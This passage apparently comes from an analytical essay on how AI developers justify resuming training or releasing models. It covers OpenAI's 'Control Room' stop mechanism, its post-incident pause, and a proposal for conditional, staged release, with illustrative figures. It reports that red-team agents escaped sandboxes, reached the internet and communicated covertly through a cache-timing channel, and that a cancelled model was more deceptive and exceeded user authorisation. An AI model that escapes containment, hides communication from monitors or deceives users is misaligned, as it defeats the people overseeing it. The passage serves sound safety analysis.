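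Test results have prevented at least one release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. thezvi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this part of the normal course of business.

OpenAI has also built part of the process into its computers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. The software that runs the model must get approval from a central service before producing output, so OpenAI can stop a job within 35 seconds of deciding to. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which was much longer in the September incident. If the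 central service fails, requests to the models are blocked. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, by contrast, conversations continued for months while the classifiers were off. OpenAI's system applied first to frontier research, and the company planned to extend it.

### The evidence for resuming training

OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, after an 11-day pause following the September incident. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and OpenAI's mistakes in configuring its own services. They also found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes one method, in which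 agents altered the data in a processor's cache and timed how long it took to load.

OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. After the Hugging Face attack, it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. A safety case can rely more easily on removing a connection than on patching it, because the developer doesn't have to show that patching fixed every flaw.

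OpenAI's claim about the remaining risk was narrow. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take effort to use, or easy routes where the monitors would detect the activity. With the easy routes, safety depends on the monitors detecting the activity quickly and on someone stopping the run in time.

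This is evidence, and more than many developers have published about such a decision. But a long list of repaired flaws mainly shows that the old system was weak. If a new team attacked the repaired system, with a pass mark set beforehand, the results would be better evidence of how secure it is now. The reports of the decision mention no such pass mark and no estimate of how many flaws remained. The evidence will also become less reliable over time, since a model may become more capable during training than the models that tested its sandbox.

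Outsiders could not assess the evidence before training resumed, because OpenAI published its account three weeks later, on 23 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. They may have found these in their summer tests, in which case OpenAI could already have known about them when it resumed training.

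OpenAI has not set a condition for restoring internet access either. It intends to do so when better safeguards "justify" it, but Engadget points out that the company has not said what those improvements would look like. If access is restored, it will therefore be hard for anyone to tell whether the safeguards met a standard or the company lowered it.

### Conditional acceptance

A developer could deal with several of these gaps by accepting a projected mitigation provisionally, much as drug regulators do with accelerated approval. Four conditions would have to be in place before the decision:

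- A limited release keeps the possible harm small while the projection is untested.
- A measure fixed in advance settles which result will count as success.
- A trigger for withdrawal settles what the developer will do if the result is bad.
- An expiry date ends the credit if nobody produces a result at all.

The expiry date covers failures that the trigger would miss. A trigger based on known misuse would not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, because nobody knew of any misuse. If the credit had expired after three months unless someone confirmed that the classifiers ran on every route, the gap would probably have been found much sooner.

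In the running example, the developer could start with a tenth of the planned access for three months, which is 2.5% of a full year's exposure. If attempts fall in proportion, the catastrophe risk during this period is at most 2.5 in 100,000, even if neither safeguard works. This is below the annual limit of 5 in 100,000, so the developer needs no credit for the safeguards in the first stage.

During those three months, the developer hires 40 people to attack the live service without telling the staff who respond to alerts. It decides beforehand that the safeguards pass if at most one attacker gets past both safeguards. If they let through 1 attempt in 100, as projected, they have about a 94% chance of passing. If they let through 1 in 10, the chance is about 8%.

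Real attackers might know methods that the hired ones do not, so the safeguards could pass this test and still fail in practice. Suppose the safeguards have a 20% chance of passing even if the projection is wrong. A pass would then raise the developer's confidence from 90% to about 98%, and the estimated risk at full access would be about 3.3 in 100,000 a year, which is within the limit. If the chance of passing despite a wrong projection were more than about 36%, a pass would not justify expanding access.

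The following table combines these conditions and uses invented figures to show how they might apply to one safeguard and one offsetting benefit. It is not the policy of any developer or regulator.

| | Claim | Evidence before release | Evidence after release | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard:** the filter and monitor | Together they stop 99% of attempts at misuse | Red-teamers attack both together; engineers check that both run on every route | At most 1 of 40 hired attackers beats both in three months; repeated checks find no uncovered route | Withdraw access if two attackers succeed or a route is uncovered; credit expires after three months without a new test |
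| **Offsetting benefit:** repairs to software | Partners with access repair 100 serious flaws in three months that they would otherwise have missed | The model finds serious flaws in software that people and existing tools have already searched | Partners with access repair at least 100 more flaws than similar partners still waiting for it | Credit falls to zero if the difference is smaller or nobody has measured it by the deadline; the release then has to meet the risk limit without it |

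The second row relies on the release being limited anyway. If the developer chooses at random which partners get access first, those still waiting show how many flaws people would have found without the model. Comparing the two groups measures how much of the benefit is due to the model, which the published counts from Project Glasswing do not. The developer still needs separate evidence to determine how much risk the repairs make acceptable.

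### Measuring first or staging exposure

Requiring developers to measure safeguards before release could rule out those they can measure only in use. Laboratory tests can't show how many criminals give up after losing an account, or how reliably tired staff answer alerts in the sixth month of a deployment. If such safeguards never count, developers have less reason to build them and may prefer safeguards that are easy to test, even if those protect people less.

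A developer can use a safeguard without counting it in the safety case, as nuclear plants did with their portable pumps. But if the case for release depends on counting the safeguard, requiring measurements of its effect before release blocks the release, and those measurements are never made. A staged release avoids this problem when the first stage is small enough to be acceptable without counting the safeguard, as in the running example. The EU Code's examples of mitigations include gradually expanding access based on monitoring.

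Staging works less well when harm does not depend on the number of users. If serious attackers try harder than others to get in, a tenth of the accounts could include most of them, and one successful attack may be enough for a catastrophe. Admitting only vetted users makes the first stage safer, but the developer then learns little about how the safeguards perform against people who would have failed the vetting. Patient attackers can also wait for the full release. Staging also doesn't help with published model files, because the developer can't recall them.

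Staging also takes time, and three months is a large part of a frontier model's commercial life. A developer that waits while its rivals release may lose customers, so it may be tempted to shorten the test or reinterpret the result. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards on 30 November 2026. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, with a first threshold based on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the shared benchmarks would include perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity might help developers agree on how capable a model is, but they would need a separate measure of how much misbehaviour their monitors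 miss.
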